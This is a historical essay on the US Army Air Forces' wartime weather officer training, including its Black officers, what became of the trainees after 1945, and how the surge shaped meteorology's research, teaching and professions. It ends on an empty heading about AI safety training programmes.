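The AAF trained Black weather officers because its segregated Black flying units needed their own. In 1941 it asked MIT to find a candidate. After an extensive search, MIT officials chose Wallace Reed, a new mathematics graduate of the University of New Hampshire, who joined the class of July 1941. He received his commission in February 1942 and took charge of the weather station at Tuskegee Army Airfield in Alabama the next month. He began with no other weather officer and five enlisted men who had just finished the school at Chanute Field. White officers held most of the other important posts at Tuskegee until the end of the war, but Reed ran the station throughout.

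In August 1941 the AAF set its requirement for Black weather officers at seven. In February 1943 the Technical Training Command asked whether that number was still correct. Headquarters confirmed it, although a count showed that 14 men had qualified or were in training. White found no explanation for the doubling.

That same winter, while the AAF was trying to find 10,000 weather officers, Judge William Hastie, the Secretary of War's civilian aide on Black affairs, was receiving many complaints from qualified Black applicants who could not get into the courses. He resigned in January 1943 over the AAF's treatment of Black servicemen and published a pamphlet about it that July. Nobody knows how many Black applicants the AAF turned away. But it had set the number of Black officers by counting posts in Black units, so more good applicants would not have raised it. The AAF therefore caused some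 of its own shortage of weather officers, though probably a small part.

White counts 14 Black graduates of the cadet course, or 0.2 per cent of the total. Black men made up 0.4 per cent of all AAF officers. The correct number of graduates may be 13, because White names only 13 who took the course. The 14th seems to be Paul Freeman, an enlisted observer who became an officer through Officer Candidate School and served about four months in weather.

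The classes were not segregated, and Black cadets studied at every school except Caltech. White found records for 12 of the 14 men he studied. Eight had degrees and the rest had at least three years of college, at a time when the AAF was accepting men with two years.

John Branche earned his commission through Officer Candidate School rather than the cadet course. He had enlisted soon after high school and taken the enlisted forecasters' course at Chanute. Between October 1943 and May 1944 he ranked 46th in accuracy among more than 2,000 AAF forecasters in the United States. His is only one case, but it suggests that a good forecaster could manage without the calculus and theory of the A course.

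Four of the officers went to the 332d Fighter Group, three of them to its squadrons. One, Luther Blakeney, died in June 1943 on a flight to check the weather. Milton Hopkins replaced him and went with the group to Italy, where he sometimes helped at the main weather station of an air base near Naples. A visiting general objected to his presence, and the arrangement ended.

White traced what most of the 15 did later:

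| Officer | Weather training | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace Reed | MIT | meteorologist in the Philippines until 1949, then small businesses |
| Charles Anderson | Chicago | cloud research for the Air Force, then university teaching |
| Horace King | Chicago | Air Force weather officer until 1964 |
| Milton Hopkins | UCLA, then Chicago | Air Force, largely high-altitude weather research, until 1965 |
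| Archie Williams | UCLA | Air Force weather officer until 1964 |
| Robert Preer | MIT | Air Force weather officer until 1963 |
| John Willis | MIT | Air Force, mostly weather equipment, until 1963 |
| John Branche | Chanute, enlisted course | doctor, specialising in children |
| Benjamin Bullock | Chicago | degree in dentistry |
| Grant Franklin | Grand Rapids | medical degree |
| Paul Byrd | Chicago | left the service in 1948, then unknown |
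| Paul Wise | Grand Rapids | died in an air accident in 1947 |
| Luther Blakeney | New York University | died in 1943 |
| Roosevelt Richardson | New York University | unknown |
| Paul Freeman | enlisted observers' course | left the service in 1945, then unknown |

At least seven of these 15 Black officers worked in meteorology after the war. Five stayed in the military, a third of the group, compared with fewer than a fifth of all weather officers. The difference could easily be chance. If each man had a one-in-five probability of staying, five or more of the 15 would stay about one time in six. But Black officers in particular had a reason to stay, since they were unsure what civilian life would offer them.

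Anderson had the most distinguished scientific career. While working on clouds as a civilian at the Air Force's Cambridge Research Laboratory, he earned a doctorate at MIT in 1960. White believes it was the first doctorate in meteorology earned by a Black scientist. Anderson later became an associate dean at the University of Wisconsin.

The Air Force's weather service began to desegregate before the rest of the Air Force. It sent Preer from the last all-Black weather detachment to Alaska in September 1947, ten months before President Truman ordered the armed forces to integrate. Five more Tuskegee airmen trained as weather officers after the war, and all five made careers of it. But none of the ten career officers rose to full colonel or commanded a squadron.

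Civilian forecasting was harder to enter. Reed went to the Philippines in 1946 as an airline meteorologist, then worked for the Weather Bureau, which was helping to rebuild the weather service there. He may have been the Bureau's first Black meteorologist, but it let him go when the project ended in 1949. The Bureau had no Black members on its regular professional staff until the mid-1960s.

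## Where the weather officers went after 1945

Most of the weather officers left meteorology after the war. Time's profile of Rossby blamed a lack of jobs, because the Weather Bureau was the only large employer and could take few of them. *Weather Is the Nation's Business* (1953), an earlier report by the Commerce Department's Advisory Committee on Weather Services, instead said that most of the wartime trainees went back to the field they had first studied, often physics, mathematics, chemistry or engineering. It said that "a number" joined the Weather Bureau or went into private practice.

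Neither Time nor the committee gave a count, and nobody seems to have tracked the whole group. The committee was in a good position to judge, since all eight members were professional meteorologists with more than twenty years' experience on average, and one, Merewether, had read the applications for the first class in 1940. Still, the committee was reporting an impression, and Time's reporter may have picked up the same impression from Rossby's colleagues.

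A rough calculation supports them. White found that fewer than a fifth of all weather officers stayed in the military, which is at most about 1,240 of the 6,200. For half of the 6,200 to remain in the field, civilian employers would have had to hire about 1,860 of them. Only 269 qualified forecasters were in civilian work at the July 1940 count, so these employers would have needed nearly eight times as many forecasters as before the war. They would also have had to turn away the Navy's forecasters and the Army's enlisted ones, who were looking for the same jobs.

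At least seven of the 15 Black officers whom White traced stayed in the field, but 15 is too few to draw many conclusions about the rest.

### The Army's weather service after the war

A shortage of jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because the AAF was trying to keep weather officers and failing. The AAF Weather Service, a worldwide command by 1945, lost more than three-quarters of its people in little over a year.

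| Date | Officers and men in the weather service |
|---|---|
| Victory in Europe, May 1945 | 19,000 |
| Victory over Japan, August 1945 | 17,800 |
| 31 December 1945 | 8,656 |
| 30 June 1946 | 4,196 |

The work did not shrink as fast, and within about a year of the last cadet class the surplus had become a shortage. The service still had to support the occupation forces and the long air routes that supplied them. It estimated that it needed 11,639 people, more than twice as many as it expected to have at the end of 1946. It planned to make weather a career service, get a fair share of the Army's permanent commissions, recall specialists to duty and train new people. It also wanted to win back some of the weather officers whom the AAF had sent to other commands since 1943.

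In the last 1945 issue of the AAF Weather Service's *Bulletin*, Colonel D. N. Yates, the chief of the service, promised the wartime officers a permanent organisation of several thousand, whose officers would be "primarily meteorologists". They could study for master's degrees and doctorates, and could hold any command or staff post suited to their rank whether or not they were pilots. This was a change, because before 1940 the Army had trained only pilots in meteorology. The officers planning the peacetime courses still thought pilots with a second qualification in forecasting would probably do most of the work.

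Yates could not offer anyone a definite job, though. He admitted he could not answer every question with certainty, and said the permanent commissions would come over three to five years. Many of his readers already had a degree in engineering or chemistry and could go home and use it.

The AAF found very few volunteers. In October 1945 it opened a new 39-week weather officers' course at Chanute Field for serving officers, including those who had already taken the B or C course. In November the weather service said it needed 1,203 officers by the following July. A survey of the AAF's commands for qualified and interested officers produced 19 new students, bringing the number in training to 41. The AAF then recruited almost as it had during the war, reusing much of the old advertising, but had little more success.

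In the winter of 1942-43 similar appeals had brought in about 30,000 applications. Those applicants expected to be drafted anyway, and a weather course offered them a scientific education and probably a commission. In 1946 the alternative was civilian life. The number of wartime applications is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that men found meteorology attractive as a career.

The service had to lower its standards for enlisted observers. In 1940 an observer needed a score of 120 on the Army's classification test, but early in 1946 the AAF temporarily accepted 90, because classes at Chanute were starting well short of their quota. Enlisted forecasters were more willing to stay. They made up most of the men who had re-enlisted by January 1946, so the service asked the AAF to cancel a forecasters' class and assign the waiting students to the service as observers.

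The service refused to lower the requirements for officers. In September 1946 it told AAF headquarters that there were not enough qualified officers who wanted the training. Even if every class filled, it would not reach its authorised strength until November 1948. It also complained that the instructors at Chanute lacked the experience and competence to teach at graduate level. Chanute had beaten all five universities in the 1944 forecasting test, so presumably many of its best instructors had since left as well.

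The service recommended a return to something like the wartime scheme. Universities would teach cadets at government expense, and the cadets would be graduates with a thorough grounding in physics and mathematics. The AAF had decided to end that kind of course three years earlier. If it had kept a modest cadet class going through 1945, it would have had a supply of new officers when the wartime ones went home. The course it did keep open, for aircrew, had 25 places, far too few to provide that supply.

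### Drawing fewer maps

The shortage also made the weather service look for ways to manage with fewer forecasters. Lieutenant Colonel John Feeley described one approach in the AAF Weather Service bulletin. During the war each station drew its own maps from the raw reports, so dozens of stations repeated much the same analysis several times a day. In the summer of 1945 a large station in the western United States might have only three forecasters and five observers, who all worked overtime and still couldn't prepare enough charts.

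Under what Feeley called master forecasting, one well-staffed station analysed the weather and sent the results by teletype to the stations around it. Peterson Field in Colorado tried this with five neighbouring stations. Four times a day it sent a surface analysis of North America and the nearby oceans, coded as a list of points. At the receiving station, an observer plotted the points and a forecaster joined them to redraw the map. Peterson Field also sent upper-air analyses and forecasts of how the maps would change. A large station that received this material could provide a complete service with four forecasters and six observers. The planners hoped the system would need half the staff they had previously thought necessary.

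Facsimile machines removed even the need to plot charts. A light scanned a finished chart mounted on a drum, a photocell turned the bright and dark areas into an electrical signal, and the receiving machine burned the same pattern onto coated paper. A chart 12 by 18 inches took 19 minutes. An unskilled operator could run the receiver, so a small station with no forecaster could give pilots properly analysed charts. By the end of 1945 the weather service had seven facsimile networks.

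Once one analyst could draw charts for many stations, employers needed fewer people to draw them. This affected the value of the wartime training, since nearly three-quarters of the hours in the A course had gone to practice with charts. Employers still needed forecasters. Feeley insisted that the man at each station was responsible for his own forecast and had to correct the master charts when local reports contradicted them. He also thought analysis was becoming more complex, which would require large staffs at the central stations.

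The civilian service later did the same. By 1953 the Weather Bureau had facsimile receivers at 76 of its stations, and most used them to reduce the number of maps plotted by hand. The Advisory Committee proposed going further by cutting the main forecast centres from 15 to five, and it expected machines to eventually take over much of the routine work.

### The Weather Bureau

The Bureau was the obvious civilian employer. Senesac writes in *NWS and AMS* that wartime demand for meteorologists led to further growth in both the Bureau and the American Meteorological Society, the field's professional body, but gives no figures. Without a count of the Bureau's new staff, nobody can say how many weather officers it hired.

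Low pay had been a familiar reason for avoiding the Bureau. The Advisory Committee called its prewar salaries "notoriously low" but found that by late in the war they roughly matched those in industry and other government agencies. A weather officer who joined in 1946 would still have found older men with much less scientific education in senior posts, which they had reached through long service. Some were very capable and had taught themselves the modern methods, but the committee thought that others could not make effective use of younger people with more training. The central office in Washington also controlled details so closely that younger staff got little experience of running anything.

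The Bureau also had little money or staff for research. The committee estimated that nine-tenths of its money and manpower went on the daily work of observing, plotting, forecasting and processing data. Research received about two and a half per cent of the budget. Before the war the Bureau had created the post of assistant chief for scientific services, probably the one Rossby took in 1939. The post fell vacant at the end of the war and was still empty in 1953.

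*Modernization and Innovation in the Weather Bureau* is kinder to the Bureau. It argues that after the war Reichelderfer and his head of research, Harry Wexler, brought the Bureau to the forefront of international meteorology. The two accounts are compatible if a few good scientists at the top were working with a small budget. The committee itself praised Reichelderfer's devotion and blamed much of the trouble on a shortage of money. It also had its own interests, since none of its members worked for the Bureau and most worked for companies or consultancies that used the Bureau's data or competed with its services.

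By 1953 the Bureau, the main civilian employer of forecasters, had the opposite problem to the one Time described. New meteorology graduates were turning down its jobs. The committee blamed low starting pay, a confused system of promotion in the lower grades, and work that was now largely confined to forecasting. It feared that the educational standard of the staff would soon fall. The surplus forecasters of 1945 were no longer available because they had found other careers.

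### Airlines and private practice

The airlines employed 94 of the country's forecasters in 1940. According to Turner, the airlines recruited mostly from the Weather Bureau, the military and the universities, and paid beginners 200 to 300 dollars a month for a 48-hour week, with good job security. After the war they wanted passengers to believe that flying was safe and comfortable, and their advertisements showed meteorologists briefing pilots. By 1953 the leading airlines had large meteorological staffs. Merewether, by then a retired colonel, ran American Airlines' staff.

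Even so, the airlines could not have taken many of the weather officers. Even if they had hired three times as many new forecasters as they had employed in 1940, they would have taken fewer than 300 officers, under 5 per cent of those trained in the war.

Rossby did not want meteorology to shrink back to its prewar size, so he urged companies to hire meteorologists or buy special forecasts from them. Time reports that he put his heart into the effort for a while, and even answered many letters, which he usually did not do. He regarded this work as promotion, not real science, and later went back to studying the waves in the upper westerlies.

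The forecasters he had in mind needed a product the Weather Bureau didn't already give away. Time reports that most of them took the Bureau's reports and worked out what these meant for a particular customer, rather than trying to forecast better than the Bureau. An oil company needed to know whether an approaching hurricane was likely to hit its offshore drilling rigs, because an unnecessary evacuation could cost many thousands of dollars. Insurance companies wanted advice on policies against losses caused by bad weather. Advice on whether to call off an outdoor fair or party brought in smaller sums.

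By 1953 the Advisory Committee had found more uses for meteorologists. Chemical companies employed them to help design plants and deal with air pollution. Gas companies used them to plan production from wells and regulate supplies, and electricity companies needed forecasts to run hydroelectric plants efficiently. Businesses too small to employ a meteorologist could hire a consultant. Several of these industries had people on the committee, including the chief gas dispatcher of Pacific Gas and Electric, an officer of an association that calculated crop-hail insurance rates, and the vice president of a weather consultancy in California.

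All of this depended on raw observations, which travelled on government teletype circuits. In 1940 a committee on relations between the Bureau and private meteorologists, known as the Compton Committee, had recommended that the Bureau control who outside the government received the observations. According to the Advisory Committee, little changed until 1946, and then largely because of the efforts of the American Meteorological Society. Time credits Rossby's campaign. Both accounts may be right, since Rossby had just finished two years as the Society's president.

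The Bureau opened the circuits only to people it licensed, so it could decide who competed with its own special forecasts for industry and agriculture. The Advisory Committee wanted to abolish the licences and let any taxpayer who bought the equipment receive the data. It accepted that some users would abuse this, but preferred abuse to rigid government control. It compared the Bureau to the Public Health Service, which fights epidemics but leaves individual patients to their own doctors. The Committee thought the Bureau should likewise issue storm warnings and general forecasts, and stop providing special services that a private meteorologist could sell.

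The comparison is fair up to a point, but it also shows how weak the new profession was. Americans were used to getting weather information free, and private forecasters could not expand until the government withdrew from part of the market. The committee did not think this had happened by 1953, seven years after most of the weather officers had gone home. It described many kinds of industrial work without saying how many people did it. The number was probably small compared with the thousands of officers who had left the military.

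Some wartime cadets made a career of meteorology. NOAA's *American Meteorological Society Oral History Project* includes an interview with Loren Crow, who had taken a chemistry degree at a small college in Iowa before he trained as a cadet at Caltech. He could have gone back to chemistry, but he had a long career in the field he trained for during the war.

### The forecast on television

Former military forecasters reached their largest audience through television. Turner traces the television weather report to the years just after the war, when a few of them persuaded local stations to put them on the air. Harold Taft, an Air Force officer who also forecast for American Airlines, later recalled that they decided to "use the briefing techniques that we used for pilots during the war". In a wartime briefing, a weather officer stood in front of a map and described the weather the crew would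 meet along its route. On television, forecasters described the viewer's next day in the same way, using a map with far fewer numbers. Some drew the map live to keep people watching.

The use of cartoons in television forecasts also came from wartime teaching. The military had used comic drawings in dozens of manuals for pilots, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *In 'Toon with the Weather*. One manual, described in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Teaching military pilots weather mechanics using cartoons* (2008), warned pilots to keep out of storms by drawing the clouds as boxers ready to fight. Turner told the newspaper that such a character let readers laugh while recognising something of themselves. Louis Allen, a former Navy forecaster, sketched cartoons on his Washington programme and gave them to viewers, and others copied him.

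From about 1948 to 1952, veterans presented the weather on television in New York and in smaller cities such as Tulsa and New Orleans. The work favored those who had learned to explain a forecast, a skill that inspectors early in 1943 had complained weather officers lacked when briefing pilots. They probably learned it more at their stations than in the classroom.

The former weather officers who presented the weather on television soon had competition. In 1952 the federal government ended a freeze on new television stations, and some of the stations that opened hired cartoonists with no training in meteorology, while others hired actresses, models and beauty queens. Cartoons went out of fashion by the 1970s, when news programmes became more serious, though the smiling suns on later weather maps descend from them. Television employed few forecasters, but Turner concludes that by the 1960s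 its presenters had become the public face of meteorology.

### The American Meteorological Society

The American Meteorological Society began in 1919 with just under 600 members, many of whom did not work in meteorology. When it doubled its annual dues to two dollars in 1922, the hobbyists began to leave and professionals came to dominate. The Society's *History of the AMS* reports "substantial growth" during and after the war but gives no membership figures for those years, so it doesn't show how many weather officers joined. If one in ten had joined, they would have outnumbered the original members.

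Rossby, the Society's president in 1944 and 1945, planned its first scientific journal, the *Journal of Meteorology*. Until then the Society had published mainly a bulletin, which began as a supplement to the Weather Bureau's review. The new journal gave meteorologists somewhere to publish that the Bureau did not control. The Advisory Committee thought the Bureau's review had never regained its prewar stature, and urged the Bureau's scientists to send their papers to the journals of scientific societies.

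The people who ran the wartime weather services and courses also held the Society's presidency from 1944 to 1951. The American Institute of Physics' *American Meteorological Society* lists them as Rossby, then Houghton of MIT, who had told the AAF in 1942 how many cadets the universities could take, then Captain Howard Orville of the Navy, then Yates.

The Society also set up a certification programme for consulting meteorologists. Before the war, hardly anyone outside the airlines had sold forecasts privately, and Time dismissed most of those who did as rural quacks who went by the moon or the fur on caterpillars. Once former weather officers began selling advice to companies, they had a reason to want customers to tell them apart from the quacks.

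In the 1950s it also tried to set a standard for television presenters by creating a Seal of Approval for experienced meteorologists who presented the weather professionally. Stations did not have to hire people who held the Seal, and many hired others. An all-male board judged the applicants, and it approved 95 men before it gave the Seal to a woman, in 1972.

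## What the surge did for research and university teaching

Time magazine wrote in 1956 that meteorology "suddenly came of age" during the Second World War, because so much of the fighting took place in the air and depended on the weather. Turner gives much of the credit to the training courses. He argues that their 6,200 graduates "swamped" postwar meteorology and dominated its new university, military and commercial organisations for decades. If he is right, the science grew partly because the AAF overestimated how many forecasters it needed.

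In 1958 a National Academy of Sciences committee, most of whose members came from outside meteorology, reviewed the field. Its report, which appears in the University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959), estimated that about 80 per cent of the wartime trainees turned to other work when the war ended. The committee did not explain the figure, which may be a guess. If it is right, about 1,240 of the AAF's weather officers stayed in the field, more than three times the 377 qualified forecasters in the whole country in July 1940. Even after most of the trainees left, those who stayed could therefore still "swamp" the profession.

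White's finding that fewer than a fifth of the officers stayed in the military is hard to reconcile with this estimate. If close to a fifth stayed, hardly anyone would have been left for the universities, the airlines or the Weather Bureau. Either the share was well below a fifth or the Academy committee's estimate of the losses was somewhat too high.

Far fewer of the officers went into basic research. In late 1958 the university committee, chaired by Henry Houghton of MIT, consulted some 150 research scientists and thought they were perhaps half of everyone doing basic research on the atmosphere in the United States, which would make the total about 300. Some of them had entered the field before the war, and others were physicists or chemists. Even if all 300 had been wartime weather officers, only about one officer in twenty would have been doing basic research 14 years after the last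 cadet class. The count leaves out applied research, which the armed services and the Weather Bureau did in their own laboratories.

### Departments and doctorates

Four universities granted advanced degrees in meteorology in 1940, according to University of Chicago Magazine, and UCLA was just starting. By 1958 the Academy committee counted 22 colleges and universities that offered professional education in meteorology, seven of them up to the doctorate.

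The university committee's membership suggests that more than seven departments offered the doctorate. Its 14 members were the heads of the departments that offered the degree, or people they had chosen, plus one representative of a university that studied the high atmosphere (probably Cornell), so 13 departments offered it. The Academy committee may have counted only the departments that regularly produced doctorates.

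Four of the 13 departments were at universities that had taught the cadets. The other nine included Wisconsin, Washington, Florida State and Pennsylvania State. Caltech was not among the 13 because its programme had ended in 1948. Chicago merged its department with geology in 1961. Training cadets gave a department staff and a reputation but did not guarantee that the university would keep the department.

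In 1959 these departments were awarding about ten doctorates a year between them, less than one each. The National Academies' *Historical Trends* puts the number of American doctorates in all subjects at about 6,000 in 1950 and reports that it had roughly doubled every decade for a century. If that growth continued through the 1950s, meteorology accounted for something like one doctorate in a thousand.

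On the same trend, doctorates in all subjects would have grown about three and a half times between 1940 and 1958. The number of meteorology departments offering the doctorate grew between one and a half and three times, depending on which committee's count is right. Comparing departments with doctorates is rough, but it suggests that meteorology's growth at the doctoral level was not unusual. Professional teaching grew faster, from five universities to 22.

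Some of the growth just after the war must have come from people resuming their education. In National Academies figures, the number of doctorates in all subjects fell sharply during each world war and then rose enormously. After 1944 the GI Bill, which gave veterans money for education, paid for many of the students. It probably made graduate study possible for some weather officers, but it would equally have paid for them to go back to chemistry or engineering. It also helped meteorology indirectly, through the physics teaching that supported Simpson.

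By the late 1950s the departments had room for more students than they could find. The university committee estimated that they could double their graduate output without adding much staff or equipment. It also warned against assuming that competent scientists would turn up from somewhere, and it listed several efforts to attract them:

- The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation agreed to pay for ten graduate fellowships of $4,000 a year, for people trained in mathematics, physics, chemistry or engineering.
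- The National Science Foundation, the federal agency for basic research, paid for a summer workshop of nearly four weeks at Chicago for 30 students.
- The American Meteorological Society arranged for research meteorologists to lecture at more than a hundred colleges.
- The Society also planned a summer programme for about thirty gifted secondary-school students.

Sixteen years earlier, a committee in Chicago had screened about 30,000 applications in one winter. The students it attracted had much the same background as those the Sloan fellowships were meant for, but they wanted a useful way to serve in the war. The courses gave the universities more people who could teach meteorology, but not a steady supply of students who wanted to learn it.

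### Nine research careers

Several people who became prominent in atmospheric research started in wartime training. Others had entered the field earlier or came to it from abroad.

| Scientist | Later work | Way into meteorology |
|---|---|---|
| Edward Lorenz | MIT professor, a founder of chaos theory | MIT's military course |
| Charles Anderson | cloud research, then the University of Wisconsin | AAF cadet at Chicago |
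| Florence van Straten | head of a technical section of the Navy's weather service | Navy course at MIT, after a doctorate in chemistry |
| Joanne Simpson | measurements and models of clouds | trained at Chicago to teach cadets |
| Bernice Ackerman | cloud physics | Navy weather observer |
| Horace Byers | thunderstorm research, head of meteorology at Chicago | Rossby's assistant from 1928 |
| Bernhard Haurwitz | theory of the atmosphere, New York University | came from Europe before the war |
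| Phil Church | University of Washington | doctorate on Atlantic surface temperatures, 1937 |
| Tetsuya Fujita | tornado research at Chicago | his own study of storms in Japan |

Lorenz made the best-known discovery of the nine. In 1961 he rounded off a few digits of one number in a computer simulation of the weather, and MIT News reports that this tiny change altered the whole long-term pattern. If the real atmosphere behaves the same way, small errors in measuring today's weather will eventually ruin any forecast, however good the equations are. Three years earlier, the Academy committee had written that if small causes in the atmosphere tend to grow into large effects, there may be a severe limit on how far ahead anyone can predict.

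Five of the nine came through wartime training, but the list cannot show how good the courses were at finding scientists, because it includes only people who became known and leaves out the thousands who left meteorology. It is also a biased sample of those who stayed. Historians wrote about Simpson, van Straten, Ackerman and Anderson partly because few women and Black scientists had made careers in meteorology, and may have paid less attention to white men who did similar work.

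It is also doubtful that any of the five needed the huge expansion of 1943. Van Straten and Ackerman trained in the Navy. Chicago would have needed some teachers like Simpson even for a smaller programme. Anderson's place came from the separate quota for Black officers, not from the target of 10,000. Lorenz's place might have come from that target, but MIT had been training cadets since 1940.

The 14 members of the university committee are a somewhat fairer sample of the people who ran university meteorology in 1959, since they weren't chosen for their life stories. Houghton and Byers had held senior posts during the war, and Haurwitz and Church were already trained scientists before it, so at most ten of the 14 were wartime trainees. Wartime trainees may have dominated the teaching staff by then, as Turner's account suggests, but their teachers' generation still ran several of the most important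 departments.

### How physics became the standard training

Before the war, physicists and mathematicians tended to look down on American meteorology as a descriptive subject with little mathematics. Few universities had a department for it, government and private donors gave it little money, and the public expected forecasts to be free. The field needed departments to train people who could make it more rigorous, but its lack of rigour made it hard to persuade universities to open them.

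Students who did find meteorology often found it through geography. The National Academies' memoir *Horace Robert Byers* describes how Byers discovered the subject in Berkeley's geography department, where a physical geographer and a climatologist mentored him. He took the university's weather observations twice a day, and the department published them in a monthly bulletin. In 1928, while Byers was still an undergraduate, the Port of Oakland recommended him when Rossby's airline project needed an assistant.

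The Academy committee thought that American meteorology had drifted away from science once the telegraph made daily forecasting practical. Organisations grew up to collect reports and issue forecasts, and by the early twentieth century the meteorologist's work had become almost a trade. The split between forecasting and science was less severe in Europe. The committee dated the recovery from the founding of MIT's course in 1928, and thought that a delay of only a few years would have done irreparable damage to the wartime effort. On this view, the mass training depended on scientific departments set up before the war.

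Turner agrees that the change began before the war. In Turner's account, most American meteorologists in the 1920s knew the weather through long experience of particular places, but by the early 1950s most thought of it in terms of measured quantities and physical laws. Aviation created customers who wanted a new kind of forecast, and the Weather Bureau was slow to provide it. That gave an opening to Rossby, Reichelderfer and the few American students and Scandinavian emigrants who worked with them. The war was their greatest opportunity, because it let them train thousands of people in their methods.

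Turner's dissertation, *Weathering Heights*, also traces the Bergen school's rise to its forecasts for Arctic exploration flights and its design of airline weather services. Meteorology became what Turner calls an "infrastructural science", an applied science that combines theory with routine observation to keep a large technical system running. The weather officers were trained for this kind of work, which gets little public attention when it goes well.

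Irving Krick of Caltech was the main exception to the Bergen group's dominance. He had his own ideas about long-range forecasting and powerful friends in the AAF. Turner argues that the Bergen group tried to isolate and discredit him, and that this left meteorologists with a lasting suspicion of long-range forecasting and of attempts to change the weather. The wartime courses strengthened the Bergen group's position because the great majority of the universities' cadets trained outside Caltech.

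Rossby wanted to train the next generation on the basis of physics, according to Noboru Nakamura, a Chicago professor who spoke to University of Chicago Magazine. The magazine describes the curriculum as two years of material in nine months, grounded in the physics of fluids. But cadets spent most of their class time practising with charts, and the Academy committee wrote that most trainees encountered meteorology only as weather forecasting. The committee also praised the courses' high entry standards, which brought in young people with excellent backgrounds in mathematics and physics.

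The courses probably did more for meteorology by selecting people than by teaching them. A cadet who already knew differential equations learned enough about the atmosphere to find its problems interesting, and could study the theory properly in graduate school if he stayed in the field. Most of the others learned to think in terms of fronts and air masses, which changed how forecasters talked about the weather but did not make them theorists.

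Other historians' accounts don't contradict Turner's, but they treat the training courses as one cause among several. Houghton (1996), in *Meteorology Education in the United States after 1945*, attributes the growing acceptance of meteorology as a science to better theory, measurements of the atmosphere in three dimensions, and the government's wartime need for forecasters. Kristine Harper has studied the later move of computer forecasting from research into daily use. The Weather Bureau, the Navy and the Air Force had jointly paid for the research. To use it, they had to find a computer, a building, money and staff, and get three institutions with different habits to work together.

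### Other causes of the growth

The European scientists had come before the cadets. Rossby, Jacob Bjerknes, Holmboe and Haurwitz were all in the country by 1940. Sverre Petterssen, the Norwegian who succeeded Rossby at MIT, left in 1942 and became one of the forecasters for the Normandy landings. Rossby's son Thomas told MIT News that his father had meant to return to Sweden in the 1930s, but stayed at first because he was enjoying himself and then because of the threat of war. So the threat of war might have kept the field's best organiser in America even if the AAF had trained nobody, but without the cadets he would have had far fewer students to influence.

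Without the surge, Rossby might also have done more research. He had planned the Chicago institute as a place for theory, but within months he was teaching cadets. According to *The Genesis of Meteorology at the University of Chicago*, the military's need for meteorologists helped get the institute founded, but the mass training delayed the founders' intended work until the war ended.

The war also produced new observations of the upper air. Just before the United States entered the war, the Weather Bureau doubled its radiosonde ascents to two a day. The armed services trained more than 10,000 weather observers, according to Turner, and their stations sent in data from places where nobody had measured the weather before. B-29 crews over Japan reported winds of up to 230 miles an hour, which carried their bombs off target and used up their fuel. Rossby suspected a connection with his long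 waves, worked out a mathematical theory of the winds and named them jet streams. This work needed aircraft, instruments and observers, but could have been done with far fewer weather officers.

The Thunderstorm Project, which Congress ordered and paid for soon after the war, is the best evidence of a direct benefit from the surplus. The Weather Bureau, the Army Air Forces, the Navy and the government's aeronautical research agency took part, and Byers directed it. Pilots flew warplanes through storms in Florida and Ohio at several heights at once, while radar tracked the rain. The flights took a little over a year, and Chicago scientists then spent two years analysing the measurements by hand. They found that a thunderstorm has three stages: it grows, matures as rain drags cold air down, and then decays. University of Chicago Magazine lists an "enormous cadre of trained personnel" among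 the project's advantages, along with its aircraft and instruments.

However, Fujita reached similar conclusions at about the same time by climbing a mountain in Japan and taking his own measurements. Byers was so impressed by what Fujita had done alone with so little that he invited him to Chicago. The large project measured much more than Fujita could have, but his work suggests that the main idea did not require a large staff of former weather officers.

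Money from the armed services probably mattered more for the universities. The Academy committee named two important reasons for the growth of academic meteorology after the war. The armed services, especially the Air Force, still needed trained people, and the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force's geophysics laboratory gave out research contracts. The committee called this support modest, but it kept research and teaching well above their prewar level. The Air Force's demand for forecasters was also a kind of training programme, but it was steadier than the wartime surge, which gave departments a reason to keep their staff from year to year.

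The contracts provided money for a year at a time, which the university committee thought had discouraged some of the best scientists from joining large projects. Government laboratories told the committee that they had to concentrate on problems of practical use to their services. Researchers who needed an aircraft had to use what the military could spare, which was often unsuitable. The committee asked for an immediate increase of $1.5 million to $2 million in university research budgets, and wanted agencies to double their support within three to five years.

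Herman (2022), a sociologist, compared weather forecasting with in-vehicle road navigation in his doctoral dissertation. The federal government paid for forecasting research consistently but withdrew its support for navigation. He concluded that government involvement does not slow the growth of knowledge and sometimes speeds it up. Two cases are too few to establish this in general, but they suggest that steady funding was important to meteorology's progress.

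Computers changed the science. Physics had been a guide for people drawing weather maps, but computers could solve the equations of motion and produce a forecast directly. Jule Charney and the mathematician John von Neumann made the first computer forecast in 1950, as part of the research that Harper describes. Charney later joined MIT, where Norman Phillips made influential calculations with a two-layer model of the atmosphere. Few people could do this work, and nine months of chart practice did not prepare anyone for it. Computers would probably have made mathematical meteorology the standard eventually, even if most working forecasters had still learned the older methods.

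### What a smaller programme would have done

If the AAF had stopped after the class of September 1942, it would have taken in 1,138 cadets and, at the usual pass rate of about nine in ten, commissioned just over 1,000 weather officers. If a fifth of them had stayed in meteorology, the field would have gained about 200 people instead of 1,240.

The universities might have managed with the 200. Seventeen new programmes with six teachers each would have needed about a hundred people, and some could have come from the older generation or the Navy's courses. But many of the 200 would have stayed in the military, and the Weather Bureau and the airlines would have wanted others. The new departments would probably have opened more slowly or with weaker staff. The doctoral programmes would have suffered less, since even with the surge they produced only about ten doctorates a year.

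The surge's effect on research depended on whether the field was short of people or short of jobs. Just after the war it was short of jobs, as Simpson found when she looked for a teaching post, so a bigger supply of weather officers could not have helped much. By October 1956 the council of the American Meteorological Society was worried that research was progressing too slowly, and listed a lack of trained people among the possible reasons, along with a lack of money and of attractive posts. By then most of the weather officers had settled into other careers, so the surplus had come about ten years too early to be of most use to research.

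The number of exceptional scientists is harder to predict. If talent had been spread evenly across the classes, a programme one-sixth the size would have found about one-sixth as many people like Lorenz. It would probably have found more, because the early classes had stricter entry requirements and the universities would have had more time for each student. But nobody could have known in advance which cadets would become important, so it would certainly have missed some of them.

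The change Turner describes in how ordinary meteorologists thought depended most on the number of newcomers. Two hundred would have been a minority beside the 377 forecasters already working in 1940, many of whom had learned the older methods, and would have had to adapt to their seniors or wait for them to retire. The actual newcomers, about 1,240 people trained in the Bergen methods, outnumbered the whole prewar profession by more than three to one.

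## How AI safety training programmes select and teach, compared with the wartime courses

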